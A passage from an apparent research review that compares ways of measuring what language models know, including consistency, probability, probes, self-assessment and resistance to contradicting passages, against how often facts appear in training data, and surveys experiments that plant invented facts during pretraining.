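That explanation is weaker than it sounds, because Marjanović and colleagues also took their static and changeable facts from PopQA. They discarded about 2,000 questions that had no suitable passage, and 2,495 of the roughly 12,000 left concerned facts with more than one edit. If Jeripity Venkata's 450 questions are typical, about 90 should concern such facts. His sample contains a smaller proportion of changeable facts than the 2024 regression, which used only those, but both draw on the same population.

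The more important difference is probably how the studies counted edits. Marjanović and colleagues counted changes to the particular fact, with a maximum of 23. Jeripity Venkata counted every revision to the subject's whole Wikidata entry, which averaged about 70. An editor who adds a Japanese spelling of Rand Paul's name increases Jeripity Venkata's count without changing the claim about who his father is. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that this may dilute the signal. His finding that page views and edit counts are unrelated (a correlation of −0.002) therefore applies only to edits to the whole entry.

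His regression doesn't rule out a modest effect even for these broader counts. The coefficient for edits was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.31. The coefficient for page views was −0.92, about twice the size of those he found for individual models, perhaps because this regression used base-10 logarithms and the others used natural ones. If so, ten times as many page views would cut the odds of following the passage by about 60%, and ten times as many edits could cut them by as much as 24% or raise them by as much as 36%.

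Although their conclusions differ, both studies found that models were less likely to adopt a false or conflicting answer about a popular subject. They disagree mainly about whether edits matter more than popularity. The 2024 study standardised page views but doesn't mention taking logarithms. Page views are uneven, ranging from 27 to 492,490 among the 450 subjects in the 2026 sample, so without logarithms a few famous subjects would dominate and the regression could understate the effect of popularity. The studies also used different models and passages, and Jeripity Venkata's models had already given their own answer in the conversation. A direct test would count edits to the specific fact for each of his 450 questions and rerun the same regression.

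The kind of question can affect resistance. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) reports that models kept their own answer in 13.4% of conflicts on PopQA and 28.4% on StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. However, StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, which may make it easier to return to the original answer by chance. A difference between datasets also can't explain why two studies that drew on PopQA disagree.

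### Methods for detecting what a model does not know

A researcher who only needs to sort facts into known and unknown might hope that the choice of method matters less. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six methods on multiple-choice questions:

- a cut-off on the probability of the model's answer
- a cut-off on the confidence that the model states
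- a classifier trained on the model's internal activations
- asking the model whether its answer is correct
- asking the model whether it needs more information
- adding "none of the above" to the options and checking whether the model picks it

The list includes neither paraphrase consistency nor resistance to contradiction, so the study mainly tests how well probability agrees with other signs of knowledge. The researchers applied the methods to six models, using 1,000 test questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag. For each pair of methods, they calculated the share of questions on which the two agreed.

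The lowest agreement between methods was 7%, for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag. Stated confidence and "none of the above" were one pair with that score, but they agreed on 54% of the MMLU questions with the same model. The highest agreement was between "none of the above" and the question about needing more information, at 62% to 89% depending on the model and dataset. Agreement didn't reliably improve with model size. When Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters were asked whether their answers were correct, the results matched the other methods only about half the time.

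Whether 7% agreement is worse than chance depends on how often each method classifies the model as knowing the answer. If two methods gave independent random verdicts, with one classifying the model as knowing the answer to 95% of questions and the other to 5%, they would agree on 9.5% of questions. If both rates were 95%, they would agree on 90.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low agreement to very different rejection rates, and they found that the procedure for choosing cut-offs sometimes set them as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01.

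The lowest and highest figures therefore partly reflect the cut-off each method uses. Two methods could rank every question in the same order and still give different verdicts on most of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer about what a model knows, but less of a problem for graded scores. Comparing the rankings would show whether the methods order the questions differently or only use different cut-offs.

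### Averages and single facts

As with answers to reworded questions, a method's average performance can stay the same while its judgments on individual questions change. Zhao and colleagues showed this by making small changes to the prompts, such as adding a typo or shuffling the answer options. They scored each method on the share of flagged questions that the model got wrong and the share of wrong answers that the method flagged. When Mistral-7B judged its own answers on MMLU, the combined score was 0.50 with both the original and the changed prompts, but shuffling the options changed its judgment on 37% of the questions.

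The slopes in ClashEval allow a rough estimate of what such averages imply for one fact. Take the steepest slope, −0.45, and suppose that a passage overturns 80% of answers with a closed-book probability of 0.1 (the 80% is invented). It would then overturn 44% of answers with a probability of 0.9. Over a thousand questions of each kind, the difference would be obvious. But if a researcher tests one fact of each kind once, and the outcomes are independent, the results would be:

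| Outcome for the two facts | Slope of −0.45 | Slope of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the more probable answer survives | 45% | 22% |
| Only the less probable answer survives | 9% | 14% |
| Both survive or both fall | 46% | 63% |

Even with the steepest slope, the test would put the two facts in the expected order less than half the time. With the shallowest slope, it would put them in the expected order less than a quarter of the time, and in the wrong order about two-thirds as often as in the expected one.

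Probability does carry some information about individual questions. Wu, Wu and Zou replaced a model's reply with its closed-book answer whenever the closed-book answer's probability ranked higher among closed-book answers than the reply's probability ranked among replies. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Replacing replies at random, often enough to keep the same share of wrong closed-book answers, gave 57.5%. The gain shows that probability helps identify the correct answer, but not that it predicts which answer the model will give.

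Testing a fact with several passages would reduce the role of chance, but the choice of passages would still affect the result. In one ClashEval example, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation was 20 mg (the reference answer is 30 mg). It kept that answer when the passage gave the dose as 3, 12 or 300 mg, but abandoned it when the passage gave 45 mg.

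## Agreement with how often a fact appears in the training data

Researchers can check all three measures against how often a fact appears in the training data, which doesn't depend on the model's replies. A good measure of storage should generally rise with this frequency, though models forget some frequent facts and retain some rare ones. The frequency is hard to count because writers can state one fact in many ways.

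### Ways of counting

The simplest count uses Wikipedia page views instead of training data. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), which introduced PopQA, Mallen, Asai and colleagues measured popularity by the page views of a question's subject and found that models recall facts about popular subjects more often. Page views count readers instead of texts, and they give all facts about a subject, such as Slovenia's capital and its longest river, the same score.

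Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), counted training documents instead. They used software to link the names in each document to entities. The count for a question is the number of documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, so the pair Slovenia and Ljubljana has a separate count from the pair Slovenia and the river Sava.

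String matching takes less computation. A program searches the corpus for the exact names and counts how often they appear close together. The maximum distance varies from study to study. Krishnan and colleagues allowed 200 tokens between a country and its capital, and Du and colleagues allowed 50 words between an entity and its answer. A wider window catches more facts that are spread over a paragraph, but it also counts more pairs of unrelated names.

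*LMEnt* refines the entity-linked count by labelling entity mentions throughout English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million passages). The researchers trained 12 models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters only on this text. The labels come from three sources. Hyperlinks added by human editors usually mark an entity's first mention in an article. An entity linker uses the context to match other names to Wikidata entries, and a coreference system connects phrases such as "the team" to the names they stand for. In the article on Josh Allen, an American football quarterback, the labels distinguish Buffalo the city from "Buffalo" as a short name for his team, the Buffalo Bills.

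### Errors in the yardstick

The researchers compared this index with plain string searches on 1,000 entities. For each entity, they sampled up to 100 retrieved passages and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each one really mentioned the entity. At least 97% of the entity index's passages passed, however many it returned. As the string searches returned more passages, their precision fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search on the standard name and to 27% for a case-insensitive search that also used aliases.

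Researchers add aliases to catch more mentions, but an alias can also match passages about something else. Buffalo's listed aliases include "City of Light", and most passages with that phrase are presumably about Paris. Searching for standard names alone, however, misses real mentions. The entity index found more correct passages than string search for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the string method. For 40% of the entities of middling frequency, it found at least 20 more than the best string search, and string searches sometimes found none.

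If every count were too high by the same factor, the ranking of facts would survive. The errors are uneven, though, because an ambiguous name like "Buffalo" collects far more false matches than "Ljubljana" does. Random errors of this kind weaken any correlation with the counts, roughly as follows:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the counts that reflects real differences in exposure. If reliability were 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.39, and Du and colleagues' correlation of −0.23 between co-occurrence and susceptibility would correspond to a true value of about −0.30. A more accurate count would therefore strengthen that result somewhat but is unlikely to turn a weak relationship into a strong one.

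How well frequency predicts accuracy also depends on what is counted. *LMEnt* compares five counts as predictors of whether its 1-billion-parameter model answers PopQA questions correctly: page views of the subject, page views of the answer, passages that mention the subject, passages that mention the answer, and passages that mention both. The number of passages that mention both tracks accuracy best. This also holds for OLMo-2-1B, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, although their training data extend well beyond Wikipedia. If resistance to contradiction behaves like accuracy, there is reason to expect that studies based on page views, such as Jeripity Venkata's, understate how closely resistance tracks how often a fact appears in the training data.

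Models of this size recall common facts far more accurately than rare ones. The best LMEnt model answered 7.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Four comparable open models scored 8.7% to 14.9% on all the questions and 66% to 74% on the frequent pairs. Making the LMEnt models larger improved their accuracy on pairs that share at least 100 passages but hardly changed it on rarer pairs.

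### What a correct count still leaves out

A passage that mentions both entities may not state the fact. One passage on Josh Allen names the Buffalo Bills, for whom he plays, and the Wyoming Cowboys, for whom he played in college. Each team gains one co-occurrence with Allen, and the count doesn't record which relation the passage describes. Two famous entities that are related in many ways can therefore have a high count for a fact that few passages state.

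Mentions may also differ in how much a model learns from them. *LMEnt* measured how often the training passages named both the subject and the answer, rather than using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". For pairs with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, the facts that the model answered correctly had a larger share of these explicit mentions than the facts it got wrong. The difference was small for pairs with 10 to 1,000 co-occurrences, and there was none for the rarest pairs, whose passages always named both. Including pronouns makes a count more complete, but not necessarily a better measure of exposure if the model learns less from them. *LMEnt* recommends settling this by replacing pronouns with names and training the model again.

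Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, start from a different weakness of string counts, which is that they miss passages that express the same knowledge in other words. They use eight models with the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a single year from 2017 to 2024. Each model scores the same question together with its correct answer by negative log-likelihood, which is lower the more probable the text. The temporal variability score is the spread of these values relative to their average:

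variability = standard deviation over the eight years / mean over the eight years

The idea is that knowledge present on the web every year should get similar scores from all eight models, whatever words the pages use, while knowledge present in only some years should get uneven scores. The researchers divided 16,239 multiple-choice items into groups with low, medium and high variability and tracked the accuracy of six other models through training. By the end of training, these models were more accurate on the high-variability items in 34 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 7.3 points after correction for guessing. They should have been less accurate on those items if high variability meant that the knowledge was scarce.

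Part of the reason is that variability is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In an invented example, two items both have a standard deviation of 0.1, but one has a mean of 1 and the other a mean of 2. The first has twice the variability, although it is the more probable text. High-variability items did have slightly better average likelihoods. Adjusting for this cut their advantage to 3.7 points, and also adjusting for how well the yearly models answered the items cut it to 1.4 points, with the high-variability group ahead in 22 of 36 comparisons. On the two ARC science sets and MMLU, the advantage remained larger, at 6.9 points after the first adjustment. The score may well be informative about when models learn different kinds of knowledge, but as Su and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure prevalence directly. It can't replace a count of how often a fact appears in the training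 data, and the problem of reworded mentions remains.

### Frequent facts and forgetting

An entity-linked corpus makes it possible to follow a fact through training. The 1-billion-parameter LMEnt model learned more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones, but it also forgot more of them, including the 5.2% of pairs with over 1,000 co-occurrences mentioned earlier. This is not necessarily evidence against a link between frequency and storage, because a model can only forget what it has learned, and the percentages appear to be shares of all the facts in a frequency group. For example, a hypothetical model might know 60 of 100 frequent facts and forget 5 of them, and know 4 of 100 rare facts and forget 2. It would have forgotten more frequent facts than rare ones, but only 8% of the frequent facts it knew, compared with 50% of the rare ones.

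Some of the losses may also be noise in the test. The researchers counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so a fact near that threshold can be counted as lost and later as learned again without much change in the weights.

Frequency doesn't explain the differences in when the model learned facts. The model gained the most facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was at its lowest. Its answers to questions about countries improved most between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and its answers about religion between steps 60,000 and 80,000. Two facts that appear equally often in the training data can therefore be at different stages of learning when training stops, which limits how well any measure of storage could agree with frequency.

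### Exposure and resistance to a false statement

*LMEnt* also includes a test of resistance, called in-context editing. The prompt states a false fact and then begins the same sentence again: "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The edit succeeds if the model continues with "Rome". The researchers used PopQA questions that at least one saved version of the model had answered correctly. For each question, they generated up to 50 false answers that were of the right type and appeared near the subject somewhere in the corpus.

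Edits succeeded most often when the subject and the original answer had appeared together in only 1 to 10 training steps, and less often when they had appeared together in 100 or more. This difference developed during training. At the first saved version, after 10,000 steps, 58% to 78% of edits succeeded, depending on the group. After about one pass through the corpus, the frequent facts had become hard to override. The rarer ones became harder to override, then somewhat easier, then harder again towards the end.

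This is more direct evidence than the susceptibility scores of Du and colleagues, because every false statement concerned the subject of the question. The outcomes also varied widely, so there was no ceiling effect like the one in most current models. The result is probably exaggerated, though, because a question entered the test if any saved version of the model had answered it correctly, and for a rare fact that one correct answer could have been a lucky guess. Some of the rare facts that false statements easily overrode may never have been stored in the model.

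The model also adopted a false answer more readily if that answer had seldom appeared with the subject, so an obscure town would replace Paris as the capital of France more easily than Rome would. One might expect the opposite, because a name that often appears with France seems more plausible in a sentence about France. Perhaps the model has already learned how Rome is related to France, and this interferes with a new relation. But an answer that often appears with one subject is probably common everywhere, so its overall frequency could also explain the result.

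The researchers then asked whether unstable facts are easier to override. They counted how often each answer flipped between correct and incorrect across six versions of the model saved from the last two-thirds of training. In the final model, edits succeeded more often for facts whose answers had flipped more often (logistic regression coefficient 0.54, z = 4.97). If the predictor is the number of flips, each additional flip multiplies the odds of a successful edit by about 1.7, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.1. The interval should be wider if the regression treated several edits to one question as independent.

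This result links resistance to how consistently the model answers over the course of training, rather than across wordings or samples. However, the analysis left out every fact that never flipped. Because the set included only questions the model had answered correctly at some point, those were mostly facts it answered correctly throughout, so the result doesn't cover the most secure facts. Facts that flipped often were also more likely to be wrong in the final version of the model, and wrong answers may be easier to displace.

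### Frequent entities and entities seen once

Ye and colleagues compared several measures on the same questions, using OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They searched the training corpus for entity names and formed a frequent group, made up of the most common entities that together account for a third of the total count, and a second group of entities whose names appear exactly once. Another model wrote four-option questions about each entity from a passage in the corpus. The OLMo models answered every question 11 times, once with greedy decoding and ten times at temperature 1. A question's sampling consistency is the share of those answers that match the most common one.

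| Measure (frequent / seen once) | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.5 / 53.6 | 87.7 / 60.9 | 92.2 / 68.2 |
| Sampling consistency | 92.7 / 74.0 | 94.4 / 76.0 | 97.0 / 82.5 |
| Length-normalised probability of the correct answer | 72.8 / 42.1 | 32.5 / 26.6 | 60.2 / 48.1 |
| Accuracy in judging its own answers | 25.4 / 43.2 | 63.7 / 47.7 | 92.3 / 67.0 |
| Average probe score for correct answers | 82.3 / 84.3 | 82.8 / 82.2 | 72.3 / 84.3 |
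| Accuracy of a probe that ranks the four options | 90.8 / 75.7 | 91.3 / 77.5 | 93.0 / 79.4 |

Accuracy, sampling consistency and probability are higher for frequent entities in all three models, as expected if these measures reflect storage. Guessing alone gives 25% accuracy, which makes the difference in accuracy look smaller than it is. After the usual correction for guessing, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy is 82% on frequent entities and 38% on the others.

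Some of the gap comes from how the model uses what it has stored. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 53.6% to 63.3% on entities seen once, but only from 86.5% to 88.8% on frequent ones. The examples were about other subjects, so they couldn't have supplied the missing facts. They made almost no difference to either group in the 32-billion-parameter model.

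Raw probabilities also can't be compared across models. On frequent entities, the 13-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one, yet the probability of the correct answer fell from 72.8% to 32.5%. When the larger model reasoned before answering, that probability rose to 77.6% with no change in the weights. The reasoning may have supplied some of the answers, but accuracy rose by less than one point, so most of the increase in probability must come from how the model distributes probability over the form of its reply. The gap between frequent and once-seen entities also shrinks, from 31 points at 7 billion parameters to 6 at 13 billion, but this does not show that frequency matters five times less in the larger model.

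### Seen once or never seen

A measure of storage should also separate facts that appeared once in a model's training data from facts that can't have appeared there. Ye and colleagues wrote questions about events after March 2025, when the last of the OLMo 2 models came out. Some came from RealTime QA, a collection of news questions, and the rest from Wikipedia's coverage of current events. To remove questions that could be answered from earlier information, the researchers rewrote each question without answer options, put it to all three models 11 times and discarded it if any answer was correct. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results with and without this filter.

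| Measure | Entities seen once | News questions, filtered | Current events, filtered | News questions, all | Current events, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.6 | 33.9 | 32.9 | 24.6 | 47.5 |
| Sampling consistency | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 67.9 | 77.3 |
| Length-normalised probability | 42.1 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| Average probe score | 84.3 | 60.9 | 64.3 | 41.6 | 80.8 |

Sampling consistency is about the same for entities that appear once in the training data as for events the model couldn't have read about. Larger models separate the two only slightly better. At 32 billion parameters, consistency is 82.5% for the entities seen once and 79–80% for the unseen events. The measure clearly identifies frequent entities but barely distinguishes one exposure from none.

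A tendency to repeat the same guess, as suggested earlier, would explain this. If the model chose at random among four options eleven times, its consistency would average only about 41%. On the unfiltered news questions, the model was right 24.6% of the time, no better than random guessing, but its consistency was 67.9%, perhaps because it favoured one option letter or the answer that sounded most typical.

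Probability separates the groups better, at 42.1% for entities seen once and at most 28.2% for later events. The comparison is still imperfect because the questions differ in more than exposure. A question about an obscure chemist has different kinds of options from one about last month's election, and the answers to news questions may use rarer words.

The filter keeps only questions that the models failed, so it should lower their accuracy. Accuracy on current events did fall, from 47.5% to 32.9%. Without the filter, the gap between once-seen entities and current events is only six points. On the news questions, however, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 33.9% with filtering, which is hard to explain if the filter only removed questions the models could answer. The two versions of that set may differ in some other way, so I would not put much weight on either news figure.

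An entity counted once may also have appeared many more times under an alias or a pronoun, because the search counted only exact matches of its standard name. The search also counted mentions of the entity, not of the fact. A question about a frequent entity can ask for something that hardly any passage mentions, so counting entities should make frequent ones look less well known than counting individual facts would.

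### Probes and self-assessment

The 84% reported earlier for rare facts is the average score that a linear probe, trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, gave to correct answers. It is not the share of questions the probe got right, and a probe that gave every answer 84%, correct or not, would produce the same figure. The probe also gave correct answers about current events an average score of 80.8% in the unfiltered set, although the model could have read about few, if any, of those events. The probe may be detecting that an answer fits its question, which a model can often judge without having stored the fact.

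The second probe, which has to pick the correct option out of four, gives more believable results. In the smallest model, it reached 75.7% on once-seen entities, against 53.6% for the model's own answers, so the activations seem to contain information that the answers leave out. But it did 15 points better on frequent entities. According to this probe, the model represents frequent facts better than rare ones, whereas the linear probe shows almost no difference at 7 and 13 billion parameters and the reverse at 32 billion. Any claim that frequency affects only recall, and not internal representation, therefore depends on which probe one trusts.

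Asking the model to judge its own answers gives a misleading relationship with frequency. The smallest model judged its answers correctly less often on frequent entities (25.4%) than on once-seen ones (43.2%). These results fit underconfidence better than overconfidence, which is how Ye and colleagues explain the model's poor self-assessment. A model that accepted all its own answers would have judged about 87% of them correctly on frequent entities, while one that rejected them all would have judged about 13% correctly on frequent entities and 46% on once-seen ones, which is much closer to the observed results.

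At 32 billion parameters, the model's self-assessment scored 92.3% on the more frequent facts and 67.0% on the less frequent ones. Accepting every answer would have scored 92.2% and 68.2%, so these figures are no evidence that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones within either group. The score is higher for frequent facts because the model's answers about them are more often right. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't correct for the balance of right and wrong answers, and anyone who uses self-assessment as a measure of storage needs that correction.

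### Studies that found little or no effect

Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, tested language models on sentences from medical abstracts that are in the Pile and on similar sentences published after the models' training. The models had to classify the relationship in each sentence as direct cause, conditional cause, correlation or none. For models trained on the Pile, accuracy on old and new sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Paraphrasing the sentences changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

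These null results are weak evidence about storage. The sentence was in the prompt, so the task tested reading rather than recall. The Pythia and GPT-J models also failed at the task, scoring between 17.5% and 25.1% where guessing gives 25%. The entropy of their answers was 1.32 to 1.35, out of a maximum of 1.39. If a model can't do a task at all, earlier exposure to the sentences can't show up in its accuracy.

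The entropy did vary with familiarity. It differed significantly between original sentences and paraphrases in the Pythia and Dolly models, and was higher for the paraphrases in the Pythia models. It also differed between old and new sentences in several models. The data support Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues' conclusion that exposure doesn't help with causal classification, but not a broader claim that exposure has no effect. The most confident model they tested, a Qwen model not trained on the Pile, often gave its answer a probability above 95% but was right 32.8% of the time, so its low entropy on this task did not come from exposure to the Pile sentences or from competence.

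Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested familiarity with documents in the prompt. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten versions of each document, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. They used rules to keep the story coherent, for example that a person must die after being born and that the parts of a total must add up. They did not count how often the real topics occur in the training data, so the study compares entities that are presumably frequent with invented ones that the researchers checked do not exist.

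All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the names, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all questions, it fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points, and by 3.4 for the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the answer was the same in both versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse.

The models showed little sign of direct recall. If they were answering from memory instead of reading, their mistakes on the invented documents should often have been the original, real-world answers, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of their mistakes on reasoning questions were of this kind. Familiarity seems to help a model process a document without causing it to repeat stored answers. This matters for resistance tests that compare famous and obscure subjects, because a model may read a passage about an obscure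 subject less accurately and give neither its old answer nor the passage's, for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested.

As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the document's real details with invented ones, accuracy fell until about half were invented and then partly recovered. A half-invented document still names people and places the model knows, but it contains false claims about them that conflict with what the model has stored. A document about wholly invented people does not create this conflict.

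### The associations compared

None of these studies compares paraphrase consistency, which is agreement across rewordings of a factual question, with a count from the training data. Ye and colleagues measured sampling consistency instead. An association is plausible, but the only support for it so far is that paraphrase consistency overlaps with measures that researchers have tested.

The table lists the main results, including earlier ones on resistance. The numbers are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show which measure agrees best with exposure.

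| Measure | Yardstick | Reported association | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | Passages that mention subject and answer | Strongest of five counts; 66% on frequent pairs, 7.4% overall | *LMEnt* |
| Accuracy on four-option questions, 7B | Entity frequent or seen once | 86.5% against 53.6% | Ye and colleagues |
| Length-normalised probability, 7B | Entity frequent or seen once | 72.8% against 42.1% | Ye and colleagues |
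| Sampling consistency, 7B | Entity frequent or seen once | 92.7% against 74.0% | Ye and colleagues |
| Sampling consistency, 7B | Entity seen once or event after release | 74.0% against 73.0–74.5% (filtered) | Ye and colleagues |
| Paraphrase consistency | Any count from training data | Not tested in these studies | – |
| Success of a false statement | Training steps with subject and original answer | Highest at 1–10 steps, lower at 100 or more | *LMEnt* |
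| Success of a false statement | Flips in correctness during training | Regression coefficient of 0.54 | *LMEnt* |
| Susceptibility score | Entity within 50 words of its answer | Rank correlation of −0.23 | Du and colleagues |
| Following a false sentence after answering | Logarithm of page views | Regression coefficients of −0.38 to −0.50 | Jeripity Venkata |
| Persuasion score, Llama-2, changeable facts | Page views | Correlation of 0.10 | Marjanović and colleagues |
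| Accuracy in classifying causal sentences | Sentence in the Pile or published later | Difference under 1.5 points | Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues |
| Accuracy with a document supplied | Famous or invented details | 1.3–5.3 points lower for invented details | Tighidet and colleagues |

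## Experiments that fix how often a model sees a fact

Counts from real training data can't show that repetition by itself makes a model store a fact more strongly, because frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways. A model might score higher on Slovenia's capital because writers have put it into many different sentences, because the answer hasn't changed in decades, or because "Ljubljana" is a good guess for almost any question about a Slovenian city.

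Researchers can separate these influences by inventing facts and adding them to the training text. An invented fact appears nowhere else, so the experimenter controls how often it appears, how many wordings it has and whether any text contradicts it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) calls each appearance an exposure.

### Facts planted during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. They resumed training partly trained OLMo models and inserted the passages into the training batches. Some models were trained on a passage ten times, once every 100 steps, some on ten paraphrases of it at the same intervals, and some on the passage only once.

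At each step, the researchers measured the log-probability of a key phrase in three kinds of closed-book prompt: a sentence copied from the passage, a rewording of it, and a sentence that combines several parts of the passage. They didn't measure agreement between wordings or test the model with prompts that contradicted the planted facts.

Each exposure raised the log-probability, and part of the gain faded before the next one. Over ten exposures the gains added up, although the first exposure tended to add the most. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion one. To track forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain survived:

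retained share = [log P(now) − log P(before)] / [log P(peak) − log P(before)]

"Before" means before the first exposure, and "peak" is the highest value shortly after the last one. If the log-probability rises from −9 to −5 and later slips to −6 (invented figures), the model retains 75% of the gain. The retained share fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. These are the slopes for the larger model, where a higher number means faster forgetting:

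| Prompt | Training so far (tokens) | Identical text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentence | 170 billion | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| | 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | 1.5 trillion | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Reworded sentence | 170 billion | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| | 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| | 1.5 trillion | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combined information | 170 billion | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| | 500 billion | 0.20 | 0.15 |
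| | 1.5 trillion | 0.16 | 0.19 |

A slope of 0.20 appears to mean that the model loses a fifth of its gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold. (The formula has no base for the logarithm, but with natural logarithms the whole gain would vanish within about 150 steps, and the models still had some of it roughly 1,000 steps after the last exposure.)

Paraphrases slowed forgetting at the two earlier stages, but this advantage had mostly disappeared by 1.5 trillion tokens. Repeating identical text also produced larger immediate gains, even on reworded prompts, and the two methods ended at a similar level. This experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer paraphrases to exact repetition at ten exposures.

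Spacing may matter as much as the count. If a fact comes back before the gain from its last exposure has faded, the gains accumulate. If the gaps are too long, Chang and colleagues infer that the model will never learn the fact. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 to 128, each exposure raised the probability more, but the model forgot faster, and the longest gap that still allowed learning became dozens of times shorter. They estimated that gap by extending the fitted lines to zero. A line with a slope of 0.20 would reach zero only after roughly 100,000 steps, far beyond what they observed.

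### A flat start to the curve

Early exposures to a fact can seem to have no effect on a model trained from scratch. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, including birthplace and employer. They tested each fact about a person in a sentence pattern that the model had not seen for that person.

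They also calculated how well a model could do if it knew how common each answer was but nothing about any individual. For example, if 200 universities were equally common, such a model would give each a probability of 0.5%. Only a score better than this baseline shows that a model has stored something about particular people. Natural question sets rarely allow such an exact correction for guessing.

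The models reached this no-knowledge baseline quickly and then stayed there for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. They began to recall individual facts only after this plateau. During it, they developed the attention patterns that connect a name with its attributes. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. Chang and colleagues' models had presumably developed such patterns long before the experiment, which would explain why they responded to the first exposure.

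How often the model sees other facts also matters. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned the rarest people's facts more slowly. The same number of exposures could therefore be enough in one corpus and too few in another.

### Repetition against variety of wording

An earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) shows that repetition alone can leave a model unable to answer questions about text it has memorised. The researchers pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and in the basic version each person had one biography of six sentences in a fixed order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had memorised the biographies, but their accuracy on the new questions was close to zero, and neither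 a larger model nor longer pretraining solved the problem. Accuracy improved greatly when each person had several biographies in different wordings, or when the sentences came in a different order. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) reports a similar improvement with only three paraphrased documents per person.

But a model also seems to learn from some facts how to store others in a form it can use, even when those others appear in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, each of whom still had a single biography. Varied biographies for some people, whom they call celebrities, also raised accuracy for people with only one. Such learning may explain why identical repetition worked better for Chang and colleagues, whose models had already seen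 hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text. Their reworded sentences were also closer to the training text than Allen-Zhu and Li's questions were.

*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) varies the number of wordings directly, using an artificial language. Its 100 "facts" are pairs of tokens, and each of ten templates surrounds a pair with random filler. During training, each fact appears in one to nine of the templates. All facts gain exposures together as training continues, so the experiment compares early with late training and few templates with many, but not frequent facts with rare ones.

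The models eventually recalled each fact perfectly in the templates where it had appeared, though this took longer when there were more templates. In new templates, recall depended on how the templates differed. With some designs, the models never recalled facts that had appeared in very few templates, however long training lasted. Recall of facts with many templates was worse at first but later became better than recall of the others, so stopping an experiment early could lead researchers to conclude that variety does harm.

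Of these experiments, the one by Behnia and colleagues comes closest to measuring paraphrase consistency. They measured accuracy rather than agreement between answers, but a model that answers correctly in every template is also perfectly consistent.

### More exposures with less recall

More training doesn't always raise recall. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on recent revisions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages, so the facts were real rather than invented. The models predicted the pages better after every pass, but their recall of the facts rose and fell. In a run of 100 passes over a smaller set of pages, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Its scores on unrelated tasks also fell sharply, so the extra training may have damaged its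 ability to answer questions in general.

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that learning depends strongly on how often an entity appeared in the original training data. Their counts of learned entities support this more clearly than their average recall does. At its best checkpoint, OLMo gained 7 points of recall on frequent entities, reaching 56%, and 9 points on rare ones, reaching 42%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 3 points on both groups. But an entity counted as learned only when its recall reached 60%, and the frequent entities started much closer to that threshold.

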